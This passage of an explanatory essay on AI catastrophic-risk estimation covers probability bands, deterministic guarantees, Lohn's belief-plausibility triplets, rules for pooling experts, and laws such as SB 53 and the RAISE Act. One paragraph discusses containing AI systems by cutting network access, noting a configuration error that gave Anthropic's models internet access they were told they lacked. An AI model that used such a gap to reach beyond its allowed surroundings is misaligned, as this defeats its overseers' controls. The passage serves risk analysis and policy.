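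Bands are hard to combine, however. If each of four steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the chance that all four happen is anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. Adding risks can also move the total into a higher band. If ten separate scenarios each fall between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, their total is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. A reader who looked only at the highest individual band would underestimate it.

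A band still requires evidence. Someone has to decide that a probability is between 1% and 10% rather than between 0.1% and 1%, and that choice can be just as wrong as an exact number, even though it is easier to make.

### Guarantees alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements. A deterministic requirement is that a system must withstand a specified event, however unlikely. For example, a regulator might require a reactor's cooling to keep working after any single component fails. The invented plant with two pumps and a shared valve would not meet that requirement, even if the valve almost never stuck.

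They recommend the same combination for AI, with guarantees for the most severe outcomes and probabilities for the rest. The guarantees would help with the dependence problem, because no one would have to estimate how several weak barriers might fail together.

Engineers can't yet give strong guarantees about how advanced AI systems will behave. They design a reactor from parts whose functions they understand, but an AI system's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers that its developers adjusted by training it on data. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

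Guarantees about an AI system's surroundings are more realistic for now. A computer with no internet connection can't be used to attack a website, whatever the AI system running on it tries to do. But someone has to check that the connection is really absent. Anthropic's models were told that they had no internet access, but the configuration error gave them access. As with the collider arguments, the estimate has to include the probability that the conditions fail. A guarantee is most useful when that probability is small and easy to check, so an unplugged cable is a much better condition to rely on than the system having safe goals.

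### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, questions whether experts should be asked for a probability. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that between one and four of its sides have a star. Lohn calls the lower bound, 1/6, your "belief" in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. The upper bound, 4/6, is its "plausibility", meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

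Lohn writes an expert's view of an AI catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and:

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] and the probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

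Very different views can share a probability. In a forecasting study that Lohn cites, a group of people concerned about AI gave a 25% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Both of these triplets give 25%:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | The expert claims to know the odds |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | The expert has almost no evidence either way |

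Lohn also shows that the concerned group and a group of sceptics, whose figure was 250 times lower, could in principle have the same belief of 0.0005. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. (Lohn thinks the two groups' actual arguments suggest that their beliefs differ too.)

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. If an expert answers "25%, but I have hardly any evidence", more research may be very valuable.

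The formula for converting a triplet into a probability works badly when there is little evidence. If N in the second triplet falls from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability jumps from 25% to 50%, although the expert's view has barely changed. An expert with the triplet [0.01, 0, 0.99] gets a probability of 100%, because there is a little evidence for catastrophe and none against it. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give about 50% in all of these cases, which is more stable but no better justified.

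Combining experts raises further problems. Suppose one is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%. The result depends on how the analyst treats the rest of their certainty and on which rule the analyst uses:

| What the experts think about the rest | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| No catastrophe will happen | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
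| No catastrophe will happen | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Dempster's rule discards the conflict, which here makes up 29% of the total, and scales up what remains, whereas Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts each have the triplet [0.1, 0, 0.9], the combined belief is 65%, which would be far too high if all ten had read the same paper. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who share their evidence. Most experts on AI catastrophe share only some of their evidence, so neither approach quite fits.

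Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts have had less practice with belief than with probability. Ordinary probability can also express ignorance, as Kaplan and Garrick's curve for a coin of unknown fairness does. A probability box does so without assuming a particular curve. Lohn's two questions seem more valuable than the arithmetic, because their answers are useful even if nobody combines them.

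### What the law asks developers to estimate

Some of these estimates now matter outside academia. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are asked to model and estimate "systemic" risks from the most advanced systems, using "state of the art" methods. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out, the Code doesn't define these methods, and experts don't agree on what they are. A company could therefore reasonably choose a fault tree, a set of bands or something else, and a regulator might struggle to compare its results with another company's.

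California's SB 53 is more specific about the harm. According to the workshop report, it requires developers of the most advanced AI to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their systems against them, and publish the results. It covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this sets a minimum for the damage, x, but not a maximum acceptable probability, p. "Plausibly" is also a weak condition, because under Lohn's definition an outcome is highly plausible whenever there is little evidence against it, which is true of many AI scenarios.

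New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. If they comply, analysts will have a better count of incidents than they had in 2026. To turn that count into a rate, analysts will also need to know how many systems were running, for how long and with what access.
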